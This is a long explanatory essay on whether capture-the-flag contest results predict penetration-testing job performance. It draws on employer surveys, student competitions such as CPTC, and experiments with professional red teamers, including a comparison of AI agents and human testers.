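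penalty = sum of (number of alerts × weight of each alert)

For one of the products, each critical alert added 500 penalty points and each medium alert added 20. Rapid password guessing was hopeless because it triggers alert after alert. Teams could restart with a clean score, but each restart after the first multiplied their later penalties.

Eight teams took control of the company network, but only one caused the simulated chemical spill at the plant. That team won the overall prize despite having the worst stealth score, because the organisers rewarded reaching the final goal more than stealth. They also made hiding easier than it is in real life by showing players their alerts on a dashboard almost immediately and turning off the software that would have blocked attacks. Still, 11 of the players' 32 techniques evaded every security product, and a red team's client would value that finding.

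### Explaining the result to a client

CTF players earn points for the flag whether or not they write up their solution, but a client pays a penetration tester for the explanation. The Hack The Box user wrote that a tester who takes over a network and walks away is not a good tester, because the value lies in explaining what happened and how to prevent it. According to *Penetration testing is boring* (2026), when testers collect poor evidence, clients dispute the findings, lose trust in the testers or can't use the report to fix the problems.

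Kolochenko also cited a 2015 survey by ISACA, a professional association, in which 72% of respondents said the biggest skills gap among security professionals was in understanding the business. Employers therefore have a reason to test for business sense, but the finding applies to the whole profession. If most security professionals lack this skill, CTF players may be no worse at it than the people an employer would hire instead.

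Reporting is also one of the easier parts of the job to teach. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) advises students to learn to write a high-quality report and to practise on each of the course's training networks. Silent Signal's founders thought candidates could easily improve at rating severity, so they did not reject anyone for doing it badly in an interview.

An invented calculation shows why it matters whether a firm can teach these skills. Suppose a tester's overall performance depends on hacking skill and on everything else, such as judgement and reporting, with everything else counting twice as much. Suppose also that applicants vary equally in both, and that being good at one says nothing about being good at the other. A perfect measure of hacking skill would then have a correlation with overall performance of

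1 ÷ √(1² + 2²) = 0.45

If training halved the differences between recruits in everything else, the correlation would rise to

1 ÷ √(1² + 1²) = 0.71

Contest rankings measure hacking skill imperfectly, so they would do worse in both cases. But a contest could leave out two thirds of the job and still help an employer choose between candidates. It would help more if Thomas Ptacek is right that people who can carry out very hard attacks also tend to be good at the rest of the work. The critics have a stronger case if judgement and communication vary widely, are hard to teach and have little to do with hacking ability. None of the critics offers measurements of these things.

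Supporters of CTFs can also point out that certification exams for penetration testers commonly use CTF-style challenges, according to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). This shows that the industry trusts such challenges, though that trust may be misplaced. Johnson notes that two of the most sought-after certificates, the OSCP and the eCPPT, also stress good documentation.

### Rare puzzles and common mistakes

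People who build practice machines have to be inventive, because players would soon get bored of finding the same way in. Company networks are much more repetitive. The Hack The Box user estimated that three quarters of tests begin with the tester already connected to the client's internal network. In most of the others, he thought, testers get in by sending an employee a deceptive email, a method CTFs normally leave out. Kolochenko, who reads players' published solutions at weekends, could remember very few that resembled testers' everyday work.

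Contest systems are also much smaller than the ones professionals test. Include Security describes a typical challenge as a single program, a website with fewer than ten addresses to test, or an encryption scheme of about 200 lines. Professional testers may face millions of lines of code that they can't run on their own machines, so they have far more to search.

Someone who has trained on puzzles might hunt for an ingenious flaw and overlook a password that staff have reused on 20 machines. They might also rate the ingenious flaw as more serious than it is. Silent Signal's founders complained about testers who do this, because clients then focus on fixing theoretical cryptographic weaknesses while far more damaging flaws stay open.

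This seems easier to fix than poor judgement about risk. Common mistakes are well documented, and a person who can exploit an obscure flaw can probably learn to spot a reused password. Organisers can also choose realistic flaws. Kern and colleagues used security audit data to choose the weaknesses in their Windows network, and Silent Signal's challenge contained flaws like those its testers find by the dozen every month. The size of a real system is much harder to reproduce in a weekend contest.

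### Contests built like a client engagement

Student teams in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition (CPTC) act as a consulting firm that tests a company's network, writes a report and presents it. Volunteers invent a new company each year, with its own staff and custom software. Padilla, in *Hurricane Labs Reflections on CPTC10 (Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition)*, explains that the organisers chose not to hide specific flags because they wanted a realistic contest. To register for that edition, teams had to fill in a security questionnaire like the ones companies send their suppliers.

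Teams that qualify go to a regional event. At the one Baldwin Wallace University scheduled for October 2026, students had from 9.30 am to 5.30 pm to test the network and until 1 am to hand in the report. The best teams go on to the finals, where they get two days with the network and present their results to a panel of executives.

*An uncomprehensive guide to doing well in CPTC*, by a University of Massachusetts student whose team came third in January 2026, says that technical work makes up only 30–40% of the score. For every advanced flaw there are at least five simple ones, such as a password left in a web page's code. Competitors still need to search a machine after taking full control of it, because it may have other vulnerabilities.

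Volunteers playing the client's staff keep interrupting the teams. One had a meeting with the chief executive in 15 minutes and wanted to know the most important problem to fix. Another, posing as an intern, offered $2,000 to have a games company hacked. Padilla's colleagues, whose job is monitoring clients' networks, watch the teams' activity during the contest. A team that locks employees out of their accounts may have to deal with an annoyed client. One year the Massachusetts team lost points for writing passwords on a whiteboard visible through a glass wall, and later lost more for doing it again. Under CPTC's *Rules of Engagement* (2022), a team that causes damage can reduce its penalty by promptly reporting what happened and how to repair it.

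Some students made the mistakes that worry critics of CTFs. *CPTC 2019* (2019), one organiser's review of that year's finals, describes a team that was testing a fictional bank and found a link to a real cryptocurrency exchange running the same vulnerable software. The team attacked the exchange and put the attack in its report. Other teams lost points for taking sensitive client data away between testing sessions. The organisers had stocked the bank's cash machines with Jamaican money because it was cheap, and some teams thought this meant the machines were fraudulent.

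Deep technical skill still helped. Stanford's team won after it found two previously unknown flaws in open-source software that the fictional bank used, and got both fixed by the end of the weekend.

Space Rogue (2017), who had more than 20 years of penetration testing experience, judged the presentations at the 2017 finals. Ten teams had about 24 hours to test a fictional online election company, write a report and prepare a talk. He said he had sat through presentations by paid firms that were "not half as polished" as the students'. He was writing for IBM, the contest's main sponsor, and he compared presentations, which can be excellent even when the testing behind them is poor.

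The students found the organisational side difficult. Ducoste, Bleiman and colleagues interviewed 18 teams from the 2018 and 2019 contests for *An Examination of Industry Standards of Success within Penetration Testing Groups*. One team had trained mostly on single machines and felt underprepared for a network in which access to one computer could open up others. Another lost track of which computers its members had already examined. A third put all its screenshots in one folder and struggled to find the right ones for the report. Several described the interruptions as stressful, but some valued the practice at dealing with clients.

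Students can learn enough to do well at the CPTC cybersecurity competition fairly quickly. UC Irvine's *ICS students win global CPTC cybersecurity championship* (2026) reports that everyone on the team that won in January 2026 was new to the contest. The university's club had run several weeks of drills and tryouts for students with no formal security training. The student leaders then trained for the rest of the year on web and Windows attacks, technical writing and presenting. At the finals, the team found 48 vulnerabilities and wrote a 120-page report. This supports the idea that a firm could teach promising CTF players the rest of the job, although the team members had competed for their places and may have learned unusually fast.

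NYU's *World’s most comprehensive student cybersecurity games announce winners of CSAW 2019* (2019) describes a contest of this kind in which school pupils tested the systems of a fictional city for signs of crime.

Even contests designed to imitate the job are much shorter than most real engagements. The Massachusetts student points out that a professional test usually takes weeks, while the CPTC finals last about 48 hours, so teams sacrifice thoroughness to get through the whole network. Students therefore have little time to show the thoroughness that Kolochenko found most lacking in the CTF players he had seen at work.

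## The case for using a CTF record only to choose beginners

Suppose two people apply to a security testing firm. One is a graduate who works in a shop and has spent her evenings solving CTF challenges. The other has tested banks' websites for six years and also plays CTFs. Some people in the industry would study the graduate's CTF record closely and pay little attention to the tester's.

The graduate's CTF record suggests that she is interested in the work, can teach herself and knows some basic techniques, and little else in her application would show this. The firm can talk to the tester's former managers, or ask him to describe a flaw he found and how he explained it to the client.

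The firm also expects to teach a beginner the parts of the job that contests leave out, but it expects someone with six years' experience to know them already.

A contest record can also be informative by itself and still add nothing to what an employer knows. In an invented example, contest scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later job performance (call this a), and a reviewer's marks for applicants' past work have a correlation of 0.6 with it (b). Contest scores and the reviewer's marks also have a correlation with each other (c). The best combination of the two measures then has a correlation R with job performance, where

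R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) ÷ (1 − c²)

Suppose contest scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, reviews of past work have a correlation of 0.6 with it, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.5. Using both gives an R² of (0.09 + 0.36 − 0.18) ÷ 0.75 = 0.36, so the combined correlation is 0.6, the same as for the review alone. An employer who can review a candidate's past work would therefore do just as well by ignoring the contests. For a graduate with no past work to review, the same contest scores raise the correlation from 0 to 0.3.

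A contest record would be worth reading for experienced applicants too if contests show something that past work doesn't. With c at 0, R would be 0.67. The value of c might be that low if most paid tests are so routine that they rarely show how a tester copes with a hard problem. Nobody appears to have measured c for penetration testers.

Past work is also useful as evidence only if the employer can see it. Testers usually can't show old reports to a new employer, because the reports describe weaknesses in somebody else's systems. The employer may have only a job title, some dates and a reference. It could set a short practical test, as Latacora did, but until then a CTF record may be some of the best evidence available. So the value of a CTF record depends on how much of an applicant's work the employer can examine, and years of experience are only a rough guide to that.

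### How employers weigh contests and certificates

Few surveys ask employers about contests by name. Hamdan, Altindal and Chan-Tin asked in *Important Factors in Obtaining a Job in Cybersecurity in the United States* whether certificates or competitions matter more for getting a first job. They recruited people through LinkedIn, email and social media in early 2025 and received 26 responses, seven of them from people who hire.

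All seven hiring managers called a certificate essential or very essential. Only 42.9% called competitions essential, while 57.1% called them helpful but not necessary. Those percentages match three and four of the seven managers, so the majority would have reversed if one of the four had answered "essential" instead. Even if the seven had been a random sample, their answers would be compatible with a true share of managers who consider competitions essential anywhere between about 10% and 82%.

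Hamdan and colleagues concluded that certificates and competitions both strengthen an application without setting it apart from others. They may be right, but they collected opinions and did not track which applicants got hired.

A much larger survey gives a similar ranking. For SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), 947 people around the world answered questions about their organisations, including how they check that people have the skills they need. They could choose more than one method:

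| Method | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Certificates | 64% |
| Skills tests when hiring | 49% |
| Internal evaluations | 48% |
| Cyber ranges and CTFs | 31% |
| Practice platforms such as Hack The Box | 30% |
| Project portfolios | 28% |

The 31% figure combines CTFs with cyber ranges, which are simulated practice networks. It also includes checks on existing staff and covers every kind of security job. The share of employers who look at an applicant's CTF results is therefore probably smaller. SANS has a commercial interest in both answers because it sells GIAC certificates and runs the NetWars contest.

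Certificates can also be useful to an employer for reasons unrelated to how well people work. In the same survey, 37% of respondents said certificates matter because clients require them, and 33% mentioned audits. A testing firm may need certified staff to win a contract even if its best tester has no certificates. Contest results are seldom useful in that way, so the gap between 64% and 31% doesn't mean employers have found certificates twice as good at identifying skill.

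The *Cybersecurity Hiring Trends Report* (2025) from ISC2, which sells certificates, covers 929 hiring managers in six countries who had recently recruited for entry-level or junior jobs. A follow-up (ISC2, 2025) defined entry-level staff as those with less than a year in the profession and junior staff as those with one to three years. Of the managers, 89% would consider an applicant whose only qualification was an entry-level certificate, and 84% said their organisations give applicants skills tests. The report has no comparable figure for CTFs.

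Employers seem to need help choosing among beginners. Only 4% of the organisations in the SANS survey said entry-level jobs were the hardest to fill, compared with 27% for jobs requiring 15 or more years' experience. Dan Houser, who chaired ISC2's board in 2024, wrote in its report that recruiters often get more than 1,000 applications on the first day, many polished by AI. A contest record could help a recruiter decide which applications to read.

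None of these surveys asked how well the people hired did their jobs, so they can't show whether the employers' methods work. In ISC2's survey, 38% of managers required CISA for entry-level jobs, even though this auditing certificate takes at least five years' professional experience to earn. Managers who require it of beginners are unlikely to have checked whether it predicts good work, and their opinions of CTFs may be no better tested.

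### Building skill and revealing it

In 2016, Intel Security and the think tank CSIS surveyed employers about the shortage of security staff. BizTech (2016) reported that 68% of respondents thought hacking competitions helped develop critical skills in their organisations. CyberScoop reported that the same 68% said competition experience was highly valued, which is a different claim. An employer might value this experience because contests make people better, or because people who are already good tend to enter them and win.

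To tell whether playing CTFs builds skill or skilled people choose to play, researchers need to test both players and non-players at the start and again later. Suppose players average 60 on a test of finding flaws, and people who have never played average 40. A year later, the players average 70 and the others 50. Both groups have gained ten points, so playing seems to have added no skill, though an employer would still have done better by hiring players. If both groups instead start at 40, and the players reach 60 while the others reach 50, playing has probably built skill. The employer could then have hired from either group and paid the recruits to play.

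In *Effectiveness of CTF education* (2022), Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues at The Hague University of Applied Sciences tried to observe learning during a contest. They ran the same three-day jeopardy-style contest twice, once as a national school competition and once for computer science students at another Dutch university. Each day had a quiz question and a practical challenge in each of six subjects, including botnets, digital forensics and web hacking. Players also earned points for answering questions about their attitudes.

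Only 17 players in the school contest and 19 in the university contest agreed to take part in the study, so Meinsma and colleagues compared individual records without attempting statistical analysis.

Almost everyone who answered the question thought CTFs were useful in education, but enthusiasm and success didn't reliably go together. One player who really liked CTFs solved few of the problems. Of the five who said they enjoyed being challenged, two solved more problems than the other three. Of six strong players, two intended to enter the Dutch qualifying contest for the European championship, three were doubtful and one was not interested.

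An employer who reads a beginner's CTF record as a sign of both interest and ability would need to look at the two separately. Someone who has entered many contests may love them without being very good, and a high scorer may not care to compete again.

Meinsma and colleagues also found no clear evidence that players improved. They solved more on the first day than on the third. Only two players did better on the third day than on the second, and neither had improved from the first day to the second.

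Three days is a short time to see learning, and some players may have got tired or bored. The records also seem to be missing some of the best players. An instructor said that some of the university students had solved everything, but none of those who agreed to take part had. The results are therefore weak evidence that contests fail to teach.

Meinsma and colleagues compared a flag to a correct answer in a written exam, which doesn't show why the student gave it or whether she knew it before the course. This suggests that a scoreboard can't show whether anyone has learned. They thought employers might value CTF players' persistence and their habit of looking things up for themselves. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure either trait.

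### What a beginner's score reveals

A university course in Singapore provides firmer evidence that beginners' scores are informative. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020) studied two homework assignments run as jeopardy-style CTFs. Students worked alone and had more than three weeks for each. Of the 120 students, 37 agreed to take part in the study, and only two of those had played a CTF before.

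Students' CTF scores, including optional bonus challenges, had a rank correlation of 0.50 with their marks for the rest of the course. Without the bonuses, the correlation fell to 0.31. The typical student got full marks on the required challenges, so those scores did little to distinguish students.

An employer choosing among beginners would learn something from a correlation of 0.50 between CTF results and final exam marks. But midterm and final exam marks had a correlation of 0.89, so the written midterm predicted the exam far better than the CTFs did. That doesn't show that a written test is a better guide to job performance, because hacking exercises may measure practical skill that the exam missed, and nobody tracked the students' performance at work.

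The scores also seem to reflect persistence. Among students who did worse than average in the rest of the course, those who spent longer on the second assignment tended to score higher (correlation 0.61). But a score like this also partly reflects how much free time someone has, as with Adam Merrill's 80 hours on the Codebreaker Challenge.

Some students had help. In two cases, a student submitted the flag for a challenge that was still locked to them, which is hard to explain unless another student had shared it. An employer reading a contest record can't check the organisers' logs for signs of this.

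Vykopal and colleagues also reviewed earlier research on competitive CTFs and noted that these contests mainly let people who are already skilled show what they can do. Beginners often find the tasks too hard or too vague, and the only feedback they get is whether a flag is right or wrong. An employer can learn little from a beginner's failure in a prestigious contest, because most beginners would fail it. Very easy contests don't separate beginners either, because too many do well, as the full marks in Singapore showed. An employer choosing among beginners needs results from a contest of medium difficulty.

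### What contests might teach

Many people in the field are convinced that contests teach. Katzcy Consulting's *Cybersecurity Games* (2016), written for a working group of a US government education programme, reports interviews with more than 25 experts. The skills they most often said competitions develop were leadership, teamwork and communication. The consultants acknowledged relying on opinions, case studies and anecdotes. The experts also talked mostly about live team events, so their views may not apply to someone who solves challenges alone at home.

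Research with students often has a similar weakness. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of contests in school education, calls the gains in technical skill tangible. It cites a programme in which students solved more than 70% of CTF tasks on average, but that figure doesn't show how many they could have solved on the first day. In a series of camps, over 90% of students said they understood security better afterwards, but people can feel this without having gained much skill.

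Vykopal and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Leune and Petrilli surveyed ten undergraduates before and after a two-week CTF and reported that the students had developed stronger practical skills. The students were also taking a cybersecurity class at the time, which might explain some of the improvement.

What people can learn also depends on the kind of contest. Lyu, Dotson and colleagues (2026), in *CTF for education*, compared four formats using published research and the contests' websites. They did not test any learners, so their comparison describes what each format gives people a chance to practise:

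| Format | What players practise | Main drawback for learners |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Finding a way into a target | One working route is enough, so players think less about other risks |
| Defence | Keeping a network running while others attack it | Organisers need a lot of time and equipment |
| Jeopardy-style | Separate problems in many subjects | Players don't search for flaws in a realistic system |
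| Wargames and story-based challenges | Linked problems, with no time limit | Players may need more technical knowledge to get started |

Lyu and colleagues concluded that learners would benefit from combining all four formats. Most contests are jeopardy-style, so their comparison also suggests that a beginner's record typically shows she has tried many techniques, but not that she can find her way around a network. An employer hiring a junior tester might reasonably give some extra credit for wargames, where one discovery leads to the next.

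It is less certain whether people can use what they learn from these exercises at work. In *HackEd*, Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek examined whether 31 popular online hacking exercises followed good teaching practice. They completed 313 challenges and interviewed or wrote to 15 organisers. Most exercises matched their difficulty to students' experience, and many had helpful online communities. But few helped students organise what they had learned or apply it in new situations. Organisers also had to balance realism against the risk of overwhelming students with irrelevant detail.

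The researchers recorded which teaching methods the exercises used but did not measure learning. They also left out contests meant purely to find the best hackers. Organizers of those contests have even less reason to help players apply their knowledge elsewhere, though a strong player may work out how to do so herself.

### Following contest players back to work at Dropbox

*Toward a Field Study on the Impact of Hacking Competitions* (Votipka, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot study at Dropbox on whether CTFs make software developers better at preventing and recognising security flaws. The study looked at what the developers did in their jobs after a contest. These developers were not penetration testers, but recognising flaws matters in both jobs.

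After a week-long CTF at the company, 28 developers, 12 of whom had played, filled in short surveys over six weeks about changes they had recently made to the company's code. The surveys asked which issues they had considered and why, without singling out security. This was sensible because people who know that a study is about security may overreport having thought about it.

Players had considered security in 19% of their changes to how the software worked, compared with 13% for the other developers. The two groups together had considered it in 17 of 124 such changes, so the 19% must represent only three or four changes to fit both percentages. If players had considered security in one fewer change, most of the gap would have disappeared.

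Seven players also took a longer test before and after the contest. They had to find four known vulnerabilities in a copy of Dropbox's code and write a secure program. Their scores rose by 1.36 points on average, and those with above-average CTF scores improved by more than that.

This could be because solving more challenges teaches people more, or because developers who learn faster both do better in the contest and improve more between tests. Only developers who entered the contest took the test, so some of the gain may have come from seeing it a second time.

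Two other measures were closer to real work. Reviewers flagged changes by one of the 18 developers who had played and two of the 17 who had not. Four players also warned the company's security team about possible vulnerabilities. That is encouraging, but the developers chose whether to play, and those who did may already have cared more about security.

Votipka and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and planned to fix problems with their methods in later rounds, but no full field study seems to have followed. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka (2020) studied security education in other ways, by reviewing hacking exercises and developing a questionnaire on how confident developers feel about writing secure software. The questionnaire could help researchers compare training methods, though it measures confidence rather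 than skill.

The dissertation does give a reason why contests might teach something useful. Votipka studied how experts and non-experts look for vulnerabilities and found that they follow the same process, but the experts had more varied security experience to draw on. Contests expose players to many kinds of flaw in a short time, so they could plausibly help beginners catch up. An experienced tester has already met many of those flaws at work and would probably gain less.

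### Training staff and sorting applicants

If contests mainly teach, a firm has reason to give its junior staff time to compete, though few employers may be doing this. In Hamdan and colleagues' small survey, all the respondents said their employer encouraged certificates, but none said their employer encouraged competitions.

The firm should consider how long applicants have played when it compares their scores, because a score would partly reflect practice. Someone who has played for six months may be a better prospect than someone with a slightly higher score after three years, because the newer player has learned faster. The firm could also hire promising people who have never played and have them learn through contests in their first months.

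If contests mainly sort people rather than teach them, paying staff to play is closer to a perk than to training. Contests would then be most useful in recruitment. A firm could use public records to decide whom to invite, then give all its beginners the same challenge, as Silent Signal did.

Contests probably both teach skill and identify people who already have it, and the existing studies are too small to show how much they do of each. Either way, a firm has little reason to reject a beginner for having no CTF record. She can start playing after she joins, and if she hasn't competed yet, she may have other evidence of ability. In ISC2's survey, 90% of hiring managers said they would consider an applicant who had only previous IT work experience.

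## What studies of contest players and working testers have measured

Existing studies have each measured only part of what is needed to show whether CTF scores predict job performance. Surveys of contest players cover their jobs but not how well they do them. Experiments on professional testers measure performance on tasks close to the job, but not the testers' contest results. The findings still help with parts of the dispute. In one experiment, people who did better on a skills test also got further in a simulated attack.

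### Contest scores, confidence and job satisfaction

New York University's CSAW contest attracts more than 10,000 entrants a year. Wee, Bashir and Memon surveyed past entrants in 2016 and reported the results in *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*. They offered a $10 gift card and got 195 usable replies. The respondents' average age was 24, and 88 of them worked in security.

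Respondents rated their confidence at 20 tasks, from backing up a computer to reverse engineering and penetration testing. They also reported their contest scores from the online scoreboard. A separate questionnaire measured their confidence in handling difficult tasks of any kind. Those with security jobs answered standard questions about job satisfaction and how well they fitted in with their employer.

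| Correlation with | Confidence in security tasks | General confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contest score | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Reaching the final | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Perceived fit with employer | 0.37 | 0.37 |

People who were more confident about security tasks tended to report higher contest scores, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24. Confidence accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24² = 0.058).

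Better players are more confident, and confident people are happier at work, but these two correlations don't imply that better players are happier at work. Confidence might depend partly on how good people are at puzzles and partly on how well their manager treats them. It would then correlate with both contest scores and job satisfaction, even if good players were no more likely than anyone else to have a good manager.

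If confidence has a correlation p with contest score and q with job satisfaction in the same group of people, the correlation between score and satisfaction can lie anywhere between these two values:

pq − √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) and pq + √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

With p = 0.24 and q = 0.32, the correlation between score and satisfaction could be anywhere from −0.84 to just under 1, so better players could be either less or more satisfied with their work. If confidence alone linked the two, the correlation would be pq, or about 0.08.

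In the survey by Wee and colleagues, general confidence was as closely related to job satisfaction as confidence in security tasks was, but it had almost no relation to contest scores. So some of what makes confident people happy at work probably has nothing to do with hacking. The survey collected both contest scores and answers about work, but Wee and colleagues did not report how the two were related.

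Even a strong correlation with job satisfaction would not have shown whether capture-the-flag skill predicts job performance. On the satisfaction scale, respondents indicated whether words such as "enjoyable" and "disagreeable" described their job, but how much testers enjoy their work may not reflect how well they do it. One of the questions about fit came closer to measuring performance because it covered whether respondents' abilities and training suited the job, but respondents were judging themselves. Wee and colleagues noted that earlier research reviews had linked this kind of confidence to performance at work, but they had no managers' ratings or work samples to test that link in security.

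Many respondents reported the score of a whole team, since teams had five members on average and the largest had 43. This may have weakened the correlation, because a skilled and confident player can end up on a poor team. Success in the contest may also have made people confident, rather than confidence leading to success. People who had a bad time at the contest were probably less likely to answer the survey.

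Wee, Bashir and Memon (2016), in *The Cybersecurity Competition Experience*, surveyed 89 security workers who had competed in CSAW. The workers said the contest had taught them skills they could use in their jobs, especially reverse engineering and analysis, and had strongly influenced their choice of career. This gives some support to the idea that contests train people. But the survey covered only people working in security, so it missed players who had tried to enter the field and failed, or who had left it. It also doesn't show whether employers should prefer the players with the highest scores.

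In the larger survey, contest entrants said they competed mainly to challenge themselves and improve their skills. Learning about careers came last, and it mattered less to people attending for at least the third time than to newcomers. An employer therefore can't assume that an applicant with years of contests on a résumé was preparing for a career.

### Professional red teamers on a simulated company network

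Experiments with professionals have the opposite gap. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 132 professional red teamers spent two days attacking simulated company networks. The researchers, most of them from the US Department of Defense and Sandia National Laboratories, hired the red teamers through companies in several states and believed the study was the largest of its kind on professionals.

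The researchers tested whether decoys would slow attackers down. The decoys were fake machines that responded to scans like real ones but rejected every login attempt. Each network had 50 real machines, and some attackers also faced 50 decoys. The researchers told some of the attackers that the network might contain deception and did not tell the others.

Everyone worked alone, with the same tools for the same length of time. The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic. Most of the red teamers also agreed to wear heart-rate monitors and take tests of reasoning, memory and personality.

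The red teamers enjoyed hard thinking more than a comparison group of American adults did, and they were less indecisive than a group of undergraduates. They did not differ significantly from students on abstract reasoning or working memory. If these results are typical, professional red teamers stand out more for liking difficult problems than for reasoning ability. Supporters of CTFs could argue that CTF players presumably like difficult problems too, but the study had no group of CTF players for comparison.

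The researchers had told the red teamers to expect "capture the flag style events" but included no flags, because they worried that flags would give people the wrong motivation and might reveal which machines were decoys. Without flags, the red teamers' progress was harder to score, and some of them were confused because they had no clear way to tell when they had finished.

Some of these professional red teamers struggled to decide when to stop without a flag. Critics of CTFs say players don't have to make that decision, because the flag marks the end of the task. Perhaps testers usually rely on a client's scope and deadline to know when they are done, or perhaps many of these red teamers were used to contests.

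Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues later argued in *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019) that contests are a poor way to study attackers. They wrote that traditional CTFs involve plenty of human behaviour but are rarely designed to measure performance, thinking or psychology. A scoreboard records that a team found a flag at 3.15 pm, but not that one member spent two hours on a false lead or whether another had better tools.

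This is a serious objection to using CTF results to study how attackers think, but a weaker one to using them for hiring. An employer may not care why one candidate beats another, as long as the better player is also the better tester. The Tularosa study could have helped to test that, because the researchers planned to measure how many vulnerabilities each person correctly identified and exploited, and how quickly. Their account of the red teamers' backgrounds covers years of experience, areas of expertise and the usual length of their engagements, but not contest results.

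Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, compared how far red teamers got with and without decoys and warnings. They found that decoys had the most effect on red teamers who also knew that deception was present. They designed the experiment to test deception, and the results don't show which red teamers were best or how an employer could have picked them out beforehand.

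### A skills test that went with better results

A later project, called GAMBiT, did compare skill with results. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid for it as part of a programme on exploiting attackers' psychological weaknesses. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, described three rounds of experiments between July 2024 and March 2025, with 19, 20 and 22 attackers. (Another account of the project, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, gives 20 for the last round.)

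Each attacker had two eight-hour days to break into a simulated business network and steal valuable data. The network had 38 machines, 13 of which formed a route from the entry point to the most protected data. The attackers had to find this route themselves. They kept notes and filled in hourly reports on the techniques they had tried.

Applicants answered a screening questionnaire and then took a cybersecurity skills test. Across the three rounds, 148 people completed the test and 100 passed, though many who passed never took part in the experiment. The researchers used the scores to divide the attackers into an "expert" division and an "open" division. IARPA (2025) lists the prediction that experts would make more progress and stay on the correct route longer.

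The expert division made significantly more progress (p = 0.0424) when the researchers ranked each attacker from 1 to 12 by the deepest part of the network they had reached. If the two divisions had been equally good, a difference at least this large would have appeared by chance about 4% of the time.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether a skills test can predict success in a realistic attack. The attackers took the test first, then spent 16 hours on a network where most machines were irrelevant to the goal. An employer choosing between these people would probably have done better by using the test than by choosing at random.

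There are several reasons not to treat the result as evidence that CTF scores predict real-world performance. Beltz and colleagues do not describe the questions in the skills test, so it may have resembled a set of CTF challenges or a written exam. They compared two divisions and did not report a correlation between individual scores and progress. Most attackers never got past the second of the 12 ranks, so the ranks did little to distinguish average attackers from poor ones. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the paper reports many comparisons.

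But people who failed the test never attacked the network, and this range restriction may have made the test look less useful than it is.

The experiment also tested how attackers responded to false leads, which an ordinary CTF score may not capture. In two of the rounds, the researchers planted clues to tempt attackers into wasting time. Some accounts had names that suggested administrator rights they didn't have. A password-protected file looked valuable but was a decoy, and 10 of the 18 attackers who came across it in one round fell for it. Attackers who faced such clues made less progress than those who did not.

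This resembles the "rabbit hole" problem that critics expect from CTF players. The project collected data on the attackers' backgrounds, personalities and attitudes to risk, and *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* says that the released files include the screening answers and scores. It would be useful to know whether experienced CTF players fell for the clues more often, but neither account of the project lists contest history among the data.

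*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes four psychological scales that all the attackers completed before starting. The scales covered willingness to take risks, tendency to question a first answer that feels right, and resistance to being swayed by how a choice is worded. These traits might help explain why one skilled attacker falls for a decoy and another doesn't, but they are not a substitute for a contest score.

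The same research programme also ran a CTF. IARPA describes data from that contest, including logs of the players' actions and their answers to a six-question test of security knowledge. A researcher could use the data to check whether people who know more do better in a CTF. Testing whether CTF skill predicts job performance would also require data on how the players performed at work.

### Ten professionals on a live university network

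Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared human testers with AI agents on a real network. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. None of the flaws had been planted. The best AI agent came second overall.

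Each tester had a student-level account and about ten working hours within four days. Lin and colleagues told them to work as they normally would and to give the client the best value. The testers had to avoid destructive actions and stay within the agreed parts of the network. University staff helped check the findings and fix the flaws.

Together, the testers found 49 different flaws. Each tester had between 3 and 13 valid findings, including at least one critical flaw that gave access to a system or administrator-level control. Two flaws appeared in most testers' reports, but most of the others appeared in only one or two. Even the two testers with 13 valid findings each missed about three quarters of the 49 flaws.

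The best testers ran automated scans and then checked the results carefully by hand. The weaker ones relied too heavily on their tools and missed opportunities. Testers who spent more time at the keyboard did not get better results. One of the best testers noted that a directory server was worth investigating later but never went back to it, although other testers reported a vulnerability there.

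Lin and colleagues saw no tester attack a system outside the scope or do anything unsafe. That is reassuring about professionals in general, but it doesn't resolve Kolochenko's complaint about CTF players, because the testers knew the researchers were recording their screens and the paper does not identify which of them had played in contests.

Scoring the work was harder than scoring a contest. For each valid finding, the researchers added points for technical complexity to points for severity:

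total score = sum of (complexity + severity) over all findings

Each flaw had two difficulty ratings from 1 to 10, one for detecting it (D) and one for exploiting it (E). For complexity, a tester received D + E points for exploiting the flaw, or D − 0.2 × E for only confirming that it existed. Severity added 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding.

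The lowest-scoring tester earned 25.4 points from three findings. One was a default password on devices that let people control computers remotely. This flaw was critical, with D and E both 3, so it earned 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 points. Another, a medium flaw worth 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 points, let users of these devices run administrator commands without a password. The last, a low-severity flaw, let outsiders connect to a computer's screen without a password. The tester confirmed it without exploiting it, and with D = 2 and E = 8 it earned 2 + 2 − 1.6 = 2.4 points.

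This scoring system gives more weight to difficult hacking than a client might. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that it departed from normal penetration testing, which favours flaws that are easy to exploit. The winner earned 67.4 points for complexity and 44 for severity. The tester who came third earned only 21.8 for complexity but had the highest severity score, 64, after confirming a long list of outdated software without exploiting most of it. A client who cared mainly about serious risks might have preferred the third-place report.

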